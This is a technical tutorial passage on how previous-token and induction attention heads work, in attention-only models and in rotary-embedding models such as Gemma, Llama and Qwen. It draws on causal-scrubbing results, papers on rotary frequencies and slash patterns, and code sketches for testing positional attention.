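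When only positional information is used, head 0.3 fails in one row, where position 1 attends to itself instead of position 0. This fits Farrell's finding that the embedding of position 0 is unlike those of neighbouring positions.

The failure doesn't show in normal use, when position 0 holds BOS. The content of BOS attracts attention anyway, so the averaged pattern looks normal again. Correcting the positional scores in that row would therefore have done little to reduce the training loss.

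Farrell also tested the model without BOS. When tokens A and B were at positions 1 and 2, after BOS, and A appeared again later, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When A and B were at positions 0 and 1, with no BOS, the probability was 0.0000072, about 7,600 times lower.

The missing step from position 1 to position 0 is an obvious possible cause, but Farrell notes that the problem could also be in the values of the previous-token head or in the queries and keys of the induction head. The underlying cause is probably that the model was trained only on sequences that start with BOS. TransformerLens adds BOS automatically only when the input is a string, so a student who tests a head on an array of random token numbers has to add BOS to the front by hand.

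### A head that looks two tokens back

Head 0.0 in the same layer shows how much the size of the positional lead matters. With positions alone, it puts 0.59 of its attention on the token two back, 0.28 on the previous token and about 0.10 on the token three back. With random tokens added, it spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens, including the current one.

The same rescaling could produce this. The weights 0.59, 0.28 and 0.10 correspond to score gaps of 0.75 and 1.8 below the peak. If normalisation shrinks those gaps to a fifth of their size, they become 0.15 and 0.35, and the previous token gets 86 percent as much attention as the token two back. Head 0.3 starts with a much larger score gap, so it is still recognisable as a previous-token head after the token content flattens its peak.

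Head 0.0's attention is also lopsided around its peak, which is two tokens back. The previous token gets nearly three times as much attention as the token three back, while the hand-written rotation would have given them equal shares.

In *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Farrell worked out what this head is for. Suppose a text contains "A X B", later "C X D", and ends with "A X". Both B and D have followed X, so the model needs the A before the final X to choose between them. The model gave B an average probability of 0.065, compared with 0.013 for D.

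Farrell then varied the number of shared tokens between the first and last token of each phrase. The model's preference for B, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities), changed as follows:

| Shared tokens | Average lead of B over D |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.13 |
| 1 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 4 | −0.14 |

The model loses the ability at about the farthest distance that head 0.0 can reach. To see which heads the model used, Farrell replaced their activations with those from a run in which the last A was a C. With one shared token, both head 0.3 and head 0.0 mattered. With two or three, head 0.0 was the most important head in the first layer.

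According to Farrell, the induction head's query contains information about the current token and the tokens before it. A positional pattern can correctly identify head 0.3 and still leave out much of the information the induction head depends on.

### Testing an account with values from another text

Redwood Research tested the usual account of induction on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, layer normalisation and shortformer-style embeddings. Its method, causal scrubbing, works as follows:

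1. State which parts of the computation matter for a behaviour and which do not.
2. Rewrite the model, without changing what it computes, so that each part can receive its own input.
3. Run the parts that supposedly matter on the real text and the others on a different text.
4. Measure the loss. If the account is right, the replacements should make little difference.

The researchers identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head by looking at its attention patterns, and picked heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They measured the loss on web text, using only examples that ended in a token after which induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads ran entirely on another text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score of an account is the share of this gap that it recovers:

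$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

In the simple account, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested, the keys come only from the previous-token head. To test the keys, they kept what head 0.0 copies from the preceding token and took everything else from the other text, including the contributions of the other first-layer heads, head 0.0's attention weights, and whatever head 0.0 copies from other positions.

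Borrowing the attention weights is the step that tests whether head 0.0 attends by position alone. If it did, its weights would be the same in both texts, and borrowing them would change nothing. This idealised head recovered 79 percent of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.171.

The researchers then tested the queries, the values and the whole account, and refined it in several steps:

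| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account of induction | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention weights from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Previous-token head and three self-matching heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
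| Self-matching heads attend only to the current token; previous-token head borrows its weights again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with a rule for unusual tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The self-matching heads are three first-layer heads that attend mostly to copies of the current token. Attending to another copy has the same effect as attending to the current token itself, because first-layer values depend only on the token embedding.

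The 35 percent is the score of the whole induction account, so it doesn't measure the positional term by itself. The weakest part of that account is the queries, which don't involve the previous-token head. Farrell's phrases with shared tokens suggest that the queries did badly because the current token alone often doesn't determine what comes next. The Redwood researchers had a similar idea, and letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised the overall score from 62 to 76 percent.

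The test that scored 79 percent also removed the other first-layer heads from the keys, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the positional term. Restoring those heads, and then letting the keys use the last three tokens, raised the score to 91 percent while head 0.0 still used attention weights from another text. Running head 0.0 and the self-matching heads normally added six more points, so changes in head 0.0's attention between texts probably account for at most about six points of the keys' score.

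The other 91 percent may not all be positional, because the borrowed weights come from a real text that begins with the same special token and so include any tendency to attend to that token because of its content. Causal scrubbing shows that the head's attention is largely the same from text to text, but it can't distinguish a positional effect from a content effect that occurs in every text.

### Apostrophes, articles and full stops

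The remaining variation occurs mostly at a few kinds of token. The tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I’ve" into two fragments. From "ve", the head skips both fragments and attends to "I". If the next token is "been", the head also skips them to some extent from there. When the previous token is "a", the head tends to attend two tokens back. It often attends more than usual to the current token when that token is a full stop, and sometimes when it is "to".

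The Redwood researchers used these observations to sort positions into two types. A position is atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or a fragment of a quotation mark or apostrophe, or if the current token is a full stop or "to". All others are typical. They then repeated the test, borrowing attention weights only from a position of the same type. The keys' score rose from 91 to 94 percent and the overall score from 86 to 89 percent.

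A rule with two categories recovers about half of the six points. The rule is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because it puts different exceptions in the same category. The head looks farther back than usual after "a" and less far back at a full stop, but the test may use the weights from one case for the other.

The exceptions for articles and apostrophe fragments depend on the token at the key, so of the four score terms, they must come from the content-content or position-content term. Either term could lower the score of such a token whenever it appears as a key.

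Content multiplies the positional weights, so the head attends more to an earlier token than to the previous one only if content outweighs the previous token's positional lead. In the invented four-token example in the first section, the previous token's scaled score was 3 higher than that of the token two back, which made its positional weight $e^3$, or about 20, times as large. For the head to attend more to the token two back, that token's content factor would have to be more than about 20 times the previous token's. A head with a larger positional lead would need a stronger content effect.

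For full stops and "to", by contrast, the exception depends on the current token. Two terms could be responsible. If the content-content term makes a full stop match itself, earlier full stops should also get more attention than usual. If a full stop's content-position scores rise from early keys to late ones, the most recent tokens should get more attention, whatever they are. The Redwood researchers did not separate these possibilities, but a student could by computing both terms for a text with several full stops.

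Heads in the docstring model vary more. *A circuit for Python docstrings* describes head 1.4, which attends to the current token and the last few tokens when the current token is a comma. When the current token is "param", a word that introduces each argument in a Python docstring, the head acts as an induction head. For most other words, such as "lemon", it attends only to BOS. No single positional pattern describes head 1.4, so whether it counts as a previous-token head depends on the text.

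### Finding the previous token without exact positions

A head can also find the previous token without precise positional embeddings. Head 4.11, in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small, is the model's sharpest previous-token head. Averaging the positional embeddings in blocks of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one embedding, barely changes its attention pattern. The head relies on signals from earlier layers, where the causal mask has already made neighbouring positions distinguishable. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers changed the head's pattern.

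Some earlier heads in GPT-2 small use token content to attend to the previous token. Their scores rise towards the most recent tokens, which would normally favour the current token, but they also give low scores to tokens that match the current one. This leaves the previous token with the highest score. Judged by its positional scores alone, such a head would look like a current-token head. The mechanism fails when the same word appears twice in a row, because the head lowers the score of both copies.

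GPT-2 small has MLP layers, but attention-only models can also get positions from the mask. In the docstring model, head 1.4 prefers the later of two argument names. Swapping their positional embeddings hardly changed this preference. It depended instead on the attention of head 0.4, whose scores are nearly constant, so its weight on each token shrinks as more tokens become visible.

A first-layer head has no earlier layer to supply such signals. If a student averages the positional embeddings of the ARENA model in blocks of ten, head 0.7 should no longer pick out the previous token within a block of random tokens.

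### Tests to add to the weight reading

Farrell's averages over random tokens make a good first test because they show content effects that occur in every text, such as extra attention to BOS. A student can run many random sequences, each starting with BOS, and compare the mean attention pattern with the positional pattern calculated from the weights. It also helps to record the spread, since the mean can hide large differences between sequences.

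Random tokens seldom contain the combinations that made Redwood's previous-token head deviate, so the next test needs natural text. The student records the attention on the previous token at each position, then averages it by current token and, separately, by previous token. Sorting the two lists brings the exceptions to the top. If the head behaves like Redwood's, full stops should stand out in the current-token list, and articles and apostrophe fragments in the previous-token list. Passages with the same word twice in a row are worth including because of the GPT-2 result.

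Neither test shows that the positional term causes the attention. For that, the student can remove it from the running model. Setting $P$ to zero is too blunt, because it also removes the content-position and position-content terms. Subtracting the positional scores just before the softmax removes only the position-position term. In the ARENA model, `scores` from the earlier code already holds the scaled table:

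```python
table = scores                        # scaled, not yet masked

def remove_position(s, hook):
    n = s.shape[-1]
    s[:, 7] -= table[:n, :n]          # head 0.7 only
    return s

loss = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores", remove_position)])
```

On random tokens, the stripe below the diagonal should disappear. If it doesn't, either the code is wrong or the head uses content, as GPT-2's earlier heads do. On natural text, some attention to the previous token may remain because of familiar word pairs such as "New York", and the amount left is an estimate of how much content contributes by itself. The loss on repeated text should rise because the induction heads no longer get reliable keys.

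To test whether position is enough, the student makes the opposite replacement, overwriting head 0.7's attention with its positional pattern and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This is a stricter test of the positional account than Redwood's borrowed weights, because the pattern contains no pull from BOS and no other effect of content. If the loss on natural text hardly changes, the weight reading captures nearly everything about where the head looks that affects the loss. Breaking the loss down by token helps, because a small average increase could hide a large one on words that follow an apostrophe.

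In a model that normalises after adding positions, the student has to rescale the table of positional scores for each text, dividing each score by the scales of $x_i + p_i$ and $x_j + p_j$ in that text before subtracting it. A table from a position-only run would subtract too much, and could make the head appear to avoid the previous token.

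## How rotary models build a previous-token head

With positional embeddings, a head's query at position $i$ can match the previous position's vector, $p_{i-1}$. Rotary embeddings, which Gemma, Llama and many other language models use, provide no such vector, so a previous-token head's higher attention at offset 1 has to come from how the model rotates queries and keys.

### Rotating queries and keys

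The scheme splits the $d_{head}$ coordinates of each query and key into pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane and has its own frequency, measured in radians per token. With the usual settings, pair $m$ has the frequency

$$g_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d_{head}}, \qquad m = 1, \dots, d_{head}/2$$

The first pair of dimensions turns by 1 radian per token and the last by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Llama 3 raises the rotary base from 10,000 to 500,000, which makes the slow pairs turn even more slowly.

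Let $R$ be the matrix that turns every pair by one step. It has one 2 by 2 rotation for each frequency along its diagonal, of the same form as the rotation in the hand-written head. At position $i$ the model replaces $q_i$ with $q_i R^i$, and at position $j$ it replaces $k_j$ with $k_j R^j$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the score before scaling is

$$(q_i R^i)(k_j R^j)^T = q_i R^i R^{-j} k_j^T = q_i R^{i-j} k_j^T$$

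The rotation in this score depends only on the offset. In column-vector notation, the score is $q_i^T R^{j-i} k_j$, where $R$ is the transpose of the $R$ used here.

Since $R$ acts on each pair separately, the score is a sum over pairs. Let $|q_i^{(m)}|$ and $\alpha_m$ be the length and angle of the query in pair $m$, and $|k_j^{(m)}|$ and $\beta_m$ those of the key. Then

$$q_i R^{i-j} k_j^T = \sum_m |q_i^{(m)}|\,|k_j^{(m)}| \cos\big(g_m (i-j) + \alpha_m - \beta_m\big)$$

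The angle between the unrotated query and key determines the offset at which each cosine peaks. If the key starts $g_m$ radians ahead of the query, which is the rotation for one position, the cosine peaks at offset 1.

### The same query and key for every token

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero and colleagues use this to construct a previous-token head. Every token gets the same query $\psi$ and the same key $\psi R$, which is the query turned by one step. The score becomes

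$$\psi R^{i-j} (\psi R)^T = \psi R^{i-j-1} \psi^T = \sum_m |\psi^{(m)}|^2 \cos\big(g_m(\text{offset} - 1)\big)$$

In the fastest pair of dimensions, for example, the query at position 5 rotates by 5 radians. The key at position 4 starts 1 radian ahead and rotates by 4, so the two end up at the same angle. The same happens in every other pair of dimensions, and for every query and the key one position before it.

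This is the same sum of cosines as in the hand-written head, including the tie between the current token and the token two back, except that the architecture fixes the frequencies. The head's weights determine only the lengths of the query and key in each pair of dimensions and the angle between them.

The construction needs a query and a key that don't depend on the token. Positional embeddings supply these automatically, because $p_i$ is present whatever the token is and the QK matrix can ignore the rest. A first-layer rotary head receives only token embeddings, so if different tokens produced queries and keys in unrelated directions, no offset would have an advantage. Barbero and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that the expected score is zero at every offset if the queries and keys are independent random vectors with normally distributed entries.

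The head therefore needs a component that all tokens share. Write each query as $\bar q + \delta_i$ and each key as $\bar k + \epsilon_j$, where $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the same for every token. The score is then

$$q_i R^{i-j} k_j^T = \bar q R^{i-j} \bar k^T + \delta_i R^{i-j} \bar k^T + \bar q R^{i-j} \epsilon_j^T + \delta_i R^{i-j} \epsilon_j^T$$

Only the first term is free of content. It plays the part of the position-position term in a model with positional embeddings.

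The shared component can come from biases. With $q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q$ and $k_j = x_j W_K + b_K$, the score contains the term $b_Q R^{i-j} b_K^T$, which depends only on the offset $i-j$. The key bias therefore affects attention in rotary models, although the softmax cancels it in additive models. With suitable biases, a head could attend to the previous token even if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were zero.

The other source of a shared query and key is the token embeddings. If they all have a common part $c$, then $c W_Q$ is the shared query and $c W_K$ is the shared key. The head has to amplify this common part and suppress the differences between tokens.

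### Why the fast pairs matter most

As in the hand-written head, the fast frequencies contribute most to separating the previous token from its neighbours. Each head in Gemma 7B has 256 dimensions, which form 128 pairs. If all the pairs had the same length, the fastest quarter would supply 99 percent of the previous token's lead over its neighbours.

The contribution of slow pairs barely changes with the offset, so a head can use them to compare tokens regardless of their positions. Induction heads match on content, so they should depend little on rotation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) supports this with a measure of how much rotation can change a head's scores. In each of four rotary models without biases, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30 percent of heads with the lowest values.

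A training experiment complicates the case for fast pairs. Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on Wikipedia, leaving some pairs unrotated:

| Pairs that the model rotates | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 4.859 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 |
| All | 4.463 |

Rotating only the fastest quarter gave 83 percent of the improvement from full rotation. But the model without rotation in that quarter matched the fully rotary one on Wikipedia and did only slightly worse on a second dataset, of instructions (perplexity 6.468 against 6.443). Fast pairs are evidently the easiest way to single out a neighbouring token, but a model can perform well without them. It might use longer queries and keys, or get positions in later layers through the causal mask. The experiment measured only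 perplexity, so it doesn't show whether these models still had sharp previous-token heads.

### What one head can do with and without rotation

Without positional encoding, a single head that reads only token embeddings can't be a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a text of three tokens, a BOS token followed by the same word twice. At the last token, the current and previous tokens have identical keys, so both get the same score $s$. If BOS gets the score $b$, the weight on the previous token is

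$$\frac{e^s}{e^b + 2e^s} < \frac{1}{2}$$

No choice of weights can raise it to one half. The earlier argument about two copies of "the" depends on the same fact. In a run of ten identical words, the limit would be a tenth.

The proof doesn't cover heads in later layers, which can use positional signals from the causal mask. But Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, where rotation is the only possible source of positional information.

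With rotation, repeated words cause no difficulty because their keys end up at different angles. The second result is that, for any maximum length $N$ and any target weight below 1, a sufficiently long $\psi$ gives the previous token more than that weight in every row that has one. The proof needs only one pair, which rotates at 1 radian per token. At that rate, a whole number of steps never makes a whole number of turns, so no other offset ties exactly with offset 1. The previous token therefore always scores highest, and a longer $\psi$ widens the gap.

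That lead can be tiny, which is why the result needs a fixed length. After 44 steps, a pair with a frequency of 1 has rotated to within 0.018 radians of seven full turns. Offset 45 then scores almost as high as offset 1, and giving the previous token 90 percent of the attention requires a scaled $|\psi|^2$ of about 14,000. After 710 steps, the pair is within 0.00006 radians of 113 turns, and the required value rises to more than a billion. As in the hand-written head, using more pairs avoids these near-repeats.

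### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of Gemma 7B's queries and keys in each pair, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotes, to find out which frequencies a trained model uses. The product of the two lengths is the most a pair can add to a score. On average, the queries and keys were much longer in the slow pairs, though the first and last layers also used the fast ones to some extent. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, didn't show this pattern.

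Two of the 16 first-layer heads stood out for their use of the fastest pairs, especially in the keys. Head 5 attends to the current token, and head 8 is a previous-token head.

The length of a pair's shared query and key is an imperfect measure of how much the pair affects where a positional head attends. A slow pair with a long shared query and key adds nearly the same amount to the score of every nearby token, and the softmax cancels that common amount.

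A more direct test compares each score with its upper bound, which a query and key of the same lengths would reach if they were perfectly aligned after rotation. For head 8, the scores at the first seven tokens after BOS were:

| Token | Upper bound | Score for previous token | Score for current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 31.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 35.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 102.4 | 18.9 | −1.5 |
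| 4 | 61.3 | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 57.2 | 13.7 | 3.1 |

Barbero and colleagues describe what Gemma learned as strikingly similar to their construction. That description fits head 5 better than head 8. Head 5's scores for the current token mostly reach 70 to 80 percent of the bound, while head 8's scores for the previous token reach only 18 to 45 percent. Barbero and colleagues attribute head 8's larger gap to the harder task of learning a one-step rotation in every pair. But head 8 works without perfect alignment. Even at token 7, where the margin is smallest, the previous token scores 10.6 higher than the current one, which gives it about 40,000 times the weight.

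### A head that looks back only for apostrophes

Another head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In "I'm", for example, the "m" attends to the apostrophe. An apostrophe one step back scores about 7 and BOS about 2, while all other tokens score between about 0 and −12.

The head combines position and content, using fast pairs to detect an apostrophe at offset 1 and a slow pair, pair 119, to attend to BOS when there isn't one. In pair 119, ordinary tokens have a query of about $(-4.1, 11.3)$ and a key of about $(11.2, -3.5)$, while BOS has a key of about $(-2.5, 1.3)$. Ignoring the small rotation, the dot product of an ordinary token's query is about −85 with an ordinary key and +25 with the BOS key. Dividing by $\sqrt{256} = 16$ gives contributions to the attention score of about −5.3 and +1.6.

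Pair 119 turns by only 0.0002 radians per token, or about a quarter turn over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens. With these vectors, both contributions keep their sign over that range. The BOS contribution would turn negative at about 11,000 tokens, which fits what Barbero and colleagues expect, that the mechanism would fail on long enough texts.

The apostrophe head also shows that a rotary head can give apostrophes a key that scores highly only at offset 1. The four terms of an additive model can't do this, because a first-layer head with positional embeddings adds one amount to a token's score for being an apostrophe and a separate amount for being one step back. In the split above, the rotary effect belongs to the third term, which combines the shared query with a token's own part of the key, so the content-free term doesn't capture it.

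### Slash patterns in three language models

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, examined rotary heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A slash pattern is a stripe of attention at a fixed offset, and a previous-token head has this stripe at offset 1. They averaged the attention at each offset over 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and excluded the first four positions because heads often concentrate attention there.

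They counted a head if its average was at least 0.1, which is a low threshold. Their list for Gemma contains 39 heads at offset 1, but only head 0.7 (layer 0, head 7, counting from zero) is sharp, with an average of 0.904. The next highest average is 0.364. Head 0.7 is probably the head that Barbero and colleagues call head 8, counting from one.

To test whether the heads depend on the text, Cheng and colleagues ran them on random tokens. To test the frequencies, they divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow bands and left some pairs in one band unrotated. In Qwen, which has 64 pairs per head, they chose six from each band. The average attention on the previous token was:

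| Head | Normal text | Random tokens | Some fast pairs unrotated | Some medium pairs unrotated | Some slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0.7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 19.13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Llama 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 0.6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |
| Qwen 21.15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

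Most of these heads attend to the previous token more on random tokens than on real text. The pattern doesn't depend on familiar word pairs, and real text tends to shift their attention to other tokens. The test shows that the pattern is largely independent of the text, but it still depends on learned weights, since most heads in the same models don't have it. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture is therefore too strong.

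The frequency test is stronger evidence than the lengths of queries and keys, because it changes the computation and measures the result. For most of the heads in the table, the fast pairs are essential. Gemma's head 19.13 is an exception, since its attention fell by the same amount whichever band was changed.

### Where the shared query and key come from

If every token had exactly the same query, the queries in a text would all have the same direction and length. For each head, Cheng and colleagues computed how much of the unrotated queries' total squared length lies along the best single direction. For Gemma's head 0.7, the figure was 89 percent for the queries and 94 percent for the keys, compared with only 34 percent for the embeddings that the head reads. Across the heads with slash patterns, the lengths typically varied by 12 percent or less.

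As the construction allows, the shared directions come from either query and key biases or a common part of the token embeddings. Gemma and Llama have no such biases, so their first-layer heads rely on the embeddings. Cheng and colleagues describe the embeddings as lying roughly on a cone, meaning that they point in many directions but all have a similar component along the cone's axis. For each head, the researchers found the direction through which its query matrix picks up the most from the embeddings, then measured each token's component along it. Across Gemma's vocabulary, this component varied by 6.9 percent of its average for head 0.7's queries and 6.2 percent for its keys, compared with 953 percent along a random direction. Llama's embeddings fit a cone less closely, with variations of 20 percent for head 0.2's queries and 25 percent for its keys.

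Qwen has large query and key biases. In its head 0.6, the key bias has a length of 467, while the token-dependent part of the key has an average length of 7. For the query, the bias has a length of 13.5 and the token-dependent part averages 6.4. Nearly all of the key is therefore the same for every token, but a sizeable part of the query still depends on the token.

### What the training proof assumes

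Cheng and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can find a rotary previous-token head in an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer. Each sequence alternates inputs with their labels and ends with a repeated input, whose label the model has to predict. As in the toy tasks described earlier, each label has to attend to the input just before it.

The proof makes three simplifying assumptions:

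- Every token embedding contains the same vector $c$, in coordinates of its own. The first layer can read only $c$, and its key matrix is fixed.
- The frequencies that act on $c$ are such that their cosines, added with equal weight, are nearly constant at every offset except zero, where the sum is higher. The frequencies that act on content are very low.
- Training changes only the query matrices, first in layer 1 and then in layer 2. The second layer starts out already able to match tokens by content.

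Under these conditions, each token in the first layer comes to attend almost entirely to the previous token. The remaining weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the sequence length. If each label were farther from its input in the data, the same argument would give a head that attends at that offset.

The second assumption has some empirical support. Cheng and colleagues summed the cosines of the frequencies that contribute most in the three language models and found a similar spike at zero. The theorem depends more on the first assumption, which gives the head a shared query and key from the start and stops it from reading anything else. The theorem therefore shows that training can find the right angle between the query and key, but not that training would produce the shared component.

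This kind of rotary head also has to learn only one rule, whereas the model of Bietti and colleagues has to learn a list of neighbouring positions. The rotary head uses the same query and key in every row, so what it learns from one label applies at all positions.

### From large models to small ones

Gemma, Llama and Qwen have MLP layers, unlike attention-only models, but this difference matters less for first-layer heads because attention in the first layer comes before any MLP. Gemma's head 0.7 therefore computes its scores from token embeddings exactly as a first-layer head in an attention-only model would, though the MLPs can still influence the embeddings and weights learned in training. Later heads, such as Qwen's 21.15, read a residual stream that contains MLP outputs, so evidence about them transfers less directly to attention-only models.

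Small models also have smaller heads than Gemma. A 64-dimensional head has eight pairs of dimensions that rotate by more than 0.1 radians per token, compared with 32 in a Gemma head, so it would need queries and keys with larger norms to give the previous token the same lead in attention score. It is also uncertain whether a small model without biases would develop a large enough component shared across its token embeddings.

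*What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes a small rotary attention-only model with previous-token heads. The model has two layers of eight heads and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its sequences have only five tokens: two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one character whose label the model has to give. A single pair of dimensions turning by 1 radian per token would be enough to single out the previous token, since the pair doesn't complete a full turn within five tokens.

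Training produced three previous-token heads in the first layer. Each one alone was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. The study identified them by examining attention patterns and disabling heads, so it doesn't show which frequencies they use or where their shared query and key come from.

The study contains a hint that these heads use content. The task requires each label to attend to the character before it but doesn't require the second character to attend to the first label, and the study notes that this second kind of attention doesn't reliably develop. A head with the same query and key for every token would attend to the previous token in both cases, because its scores would depend only on the offset. If a head attends to the previous token only from labels, its queries or keys must differ between labels and characters.

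## Reading a rotary head from its weights

The ARENA calculation multiplies a head's QK matrix by $P$ on both sides. A rotary model has no $P$, and its QK matrix doesn't determine the scores by itself. In terms of the inputs $z_i$ and $z_j$ and the one-step rotation $R$, the score is

$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\; s_{ij} = z_i\, W_Q R^{\,i-j}\, W_K^T\, z_j^T$$

Each offset $\Delta = i - j$ therefore has its own QK matrix, $M_\Delta = W_Q R^\Delta W_K^T$. Leaving out the rotation gives $M_0 = W_Q W_K^T$, the matrix of scores at offset 0. At that offset the query and key come from the same token, so $M_0$'s scores for pairs of different tokens never occur in a text.

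This makes the weights of a rotary head harder to read, and is presumably the distortion of QK matrices that Elhage and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer their own scheme. They also note that how a rotary head can attend most strongly at a fixed offset is straightforward to explain, whereas their own scheme needs the argument about rotating sinusoids.

The matrices in the family are closely related. Let $W_Q^{(m)}$ and $W_K^{(m)}$ be the two columns that belong to pair $m$, and let $J$ be a quarter turn. Then

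$$M_\Delta = \sum_m \cos(g_m \Delta)\, W_Q^{(m)} W_K^{(m)T} + \sin(g_m \Delta)\, W_Q^{(m)} J\, W_K^{(m)T}$$

A 64-dimensional rotary head has 32 pairs of dimensions, so its QK matrix at any offset is a linear combination of 64 fixed matrices, each of rank at most 2. These matrices all take token vectors as input, and no combination of them gives a table of positions.

### Position multiplies content

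Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, divide positional encodings into additive and multiplicative ones. They treat a head's input as a content part plus a position part, which gives the four familiar tables of scores. Additive schemes sum these tables. Rotary encoding multiplies their sum, entry by entry, by a table $G_e$ that depends only on the offset:

$$\mathrm{Re}\big\{(G_{cc} + G_{cp} + G_{pc} + G_{pp}) \circ G_e\big\}$$

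The formula treats the two coordinates of a pair as one complex number. It holds for only one pair at a time, because each pair rotates at its own speed.

A first-layer rotary head receives no position vectors, so only the content-content table remains. Setting the token embeddings to zero isolates the positional scores in the ARENA model, but in a rotary model without biases it makes every first-layer score zero, so the head attends evenly to all visible tokens whatever its weights are.

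*LLM Biases* (2026) describes the same difficulty using the sum of cosines. The amplitudes and phases depend on the pair of tokens, so it is hard to isolate a factor that depends only on position. Any substitute for the positional QK matrix therefore has to assume something about content.

### Scores for an average query and key

The most direct substitute replaces every query and key with its average, $\bar q$ and $\bar k$, taken before rotation. The score then depends only on the offset:

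$$\bar s(\Delta) = \frac{\bar q R^\Delta \bar k^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Plotted against the offset, this gives a single curve, and a previous-token head should have its peak at 1. The calculation is short:

```python
# Q, K: unrotated queries and keys, one row per token
# g: rotation speed of each pair, in radians per token
def pairs(v):
    return torch.complex(v[0::2], v[1::2])

q, k   = pairs(Q.mean(0)), pairs(K.mean(0))
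offset = torch.arange(n)
turn   = torch.exp(1j * offset[:, None] * g)
curve  = (q * k.conj() * turn).real.sum(-1) / d_head ** 0.5
kernel = curve.softmax(0)
```

This code pairs adjacent coordinates. Some implementations instead pair each coordinate in the first half of the vector with one in the second half, and the student has to use the same pairing as the model. In the first layer, `Q` and `K` can come from the normalised token embeddings, so the student can compute the curve from the weights alone. In later layers, the student has to run the model on text to collect `Q` and `K`.

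A small example shows what the average can hide. Take a head with two pairs, turning at 1 and 0.1 radians per token. The shared query is $(1, 0)$ in each pair, and the shared key is the same vector turned one step ahead. Now give the current token its own addition to the query, $(0, -t)$ in the fast pair. The score, up to a constant multiplier, becomes

$$\cos(\Delta - 1) + \cos(0.1(\Delta - 1)) + t \sin(\Delta - 1)$$

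With ten visible tokens and a multiplier of 10, the scores and the resulting shares of attention are:

| Offset | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 1.54 (1%) | 1.11 (<1%) | 0.69 (<1%) |
| 1 (previous token) | 2.00 (87%) | 2.00 (53%) | 2.00 (2%) |
| 2 | 1.54 (1%) | 1.96 (34%) | 2.38 (86%) |
| 3 | 0.56 (<1%) | 1.02 (<1%) | 1.47 (<1%) |
| 7 | 1.79 (10%) | 1.65 (2%) | 1.51 (<1%) |
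| 8 | 1.52 (1%) | 1.85 (11%) | 2.18 (12%) |

Changing $t$ tilts the score curve around the previous token, whose score stays the same. When $t$ exceeds about 0.55, the token two back scores higher than the previous token. When $t = -1$, the curve tilts the other way and the current token gets 87 percent of the attention.

Suppose half the tokens in the vocabulary have $t = 1$ and the other half have $t = -1$. Their average query is the shared query, so the average curve is that of a good previous-token head, even though no token in this model puts more than 2 percent of its attention on the previous token.

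### How well the average works in trained models

*TriAttention* (2026) uses such curves to decide which keys a language model can drop from memory during long reasoning. To check whether one average can stand in for all the vectors, it measures their concentration:

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[q] \rVert}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert q \rVert]}$$

The value is 1 if all the queries point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. In Qwen3-8B, about 90 percent of heads had a value above 0.95, and the average was nearly the same for mathematics, code and chat.

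The problem in the example can go unnoticed even with a value this high. The concentration there is 0.71 in the fast pair and 0.82 over the whole query. Making the slow part of the query ten times longer and the slow part of the key ten times shorter leaves every score unchanged but raises the whole query's concentration to 0.995. A student should therefore compute the concentration separately for each pair, as *TriAttention* does when it weights its scores.

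*TriAttention* also correlated the scores predicted by the curves with the actual scores. It did this for each query in a text of about 10,000 tokens, at offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer, and the mean over all heads was above 0.5 in each of three models. The averages therefore contain information about distance in many heads.

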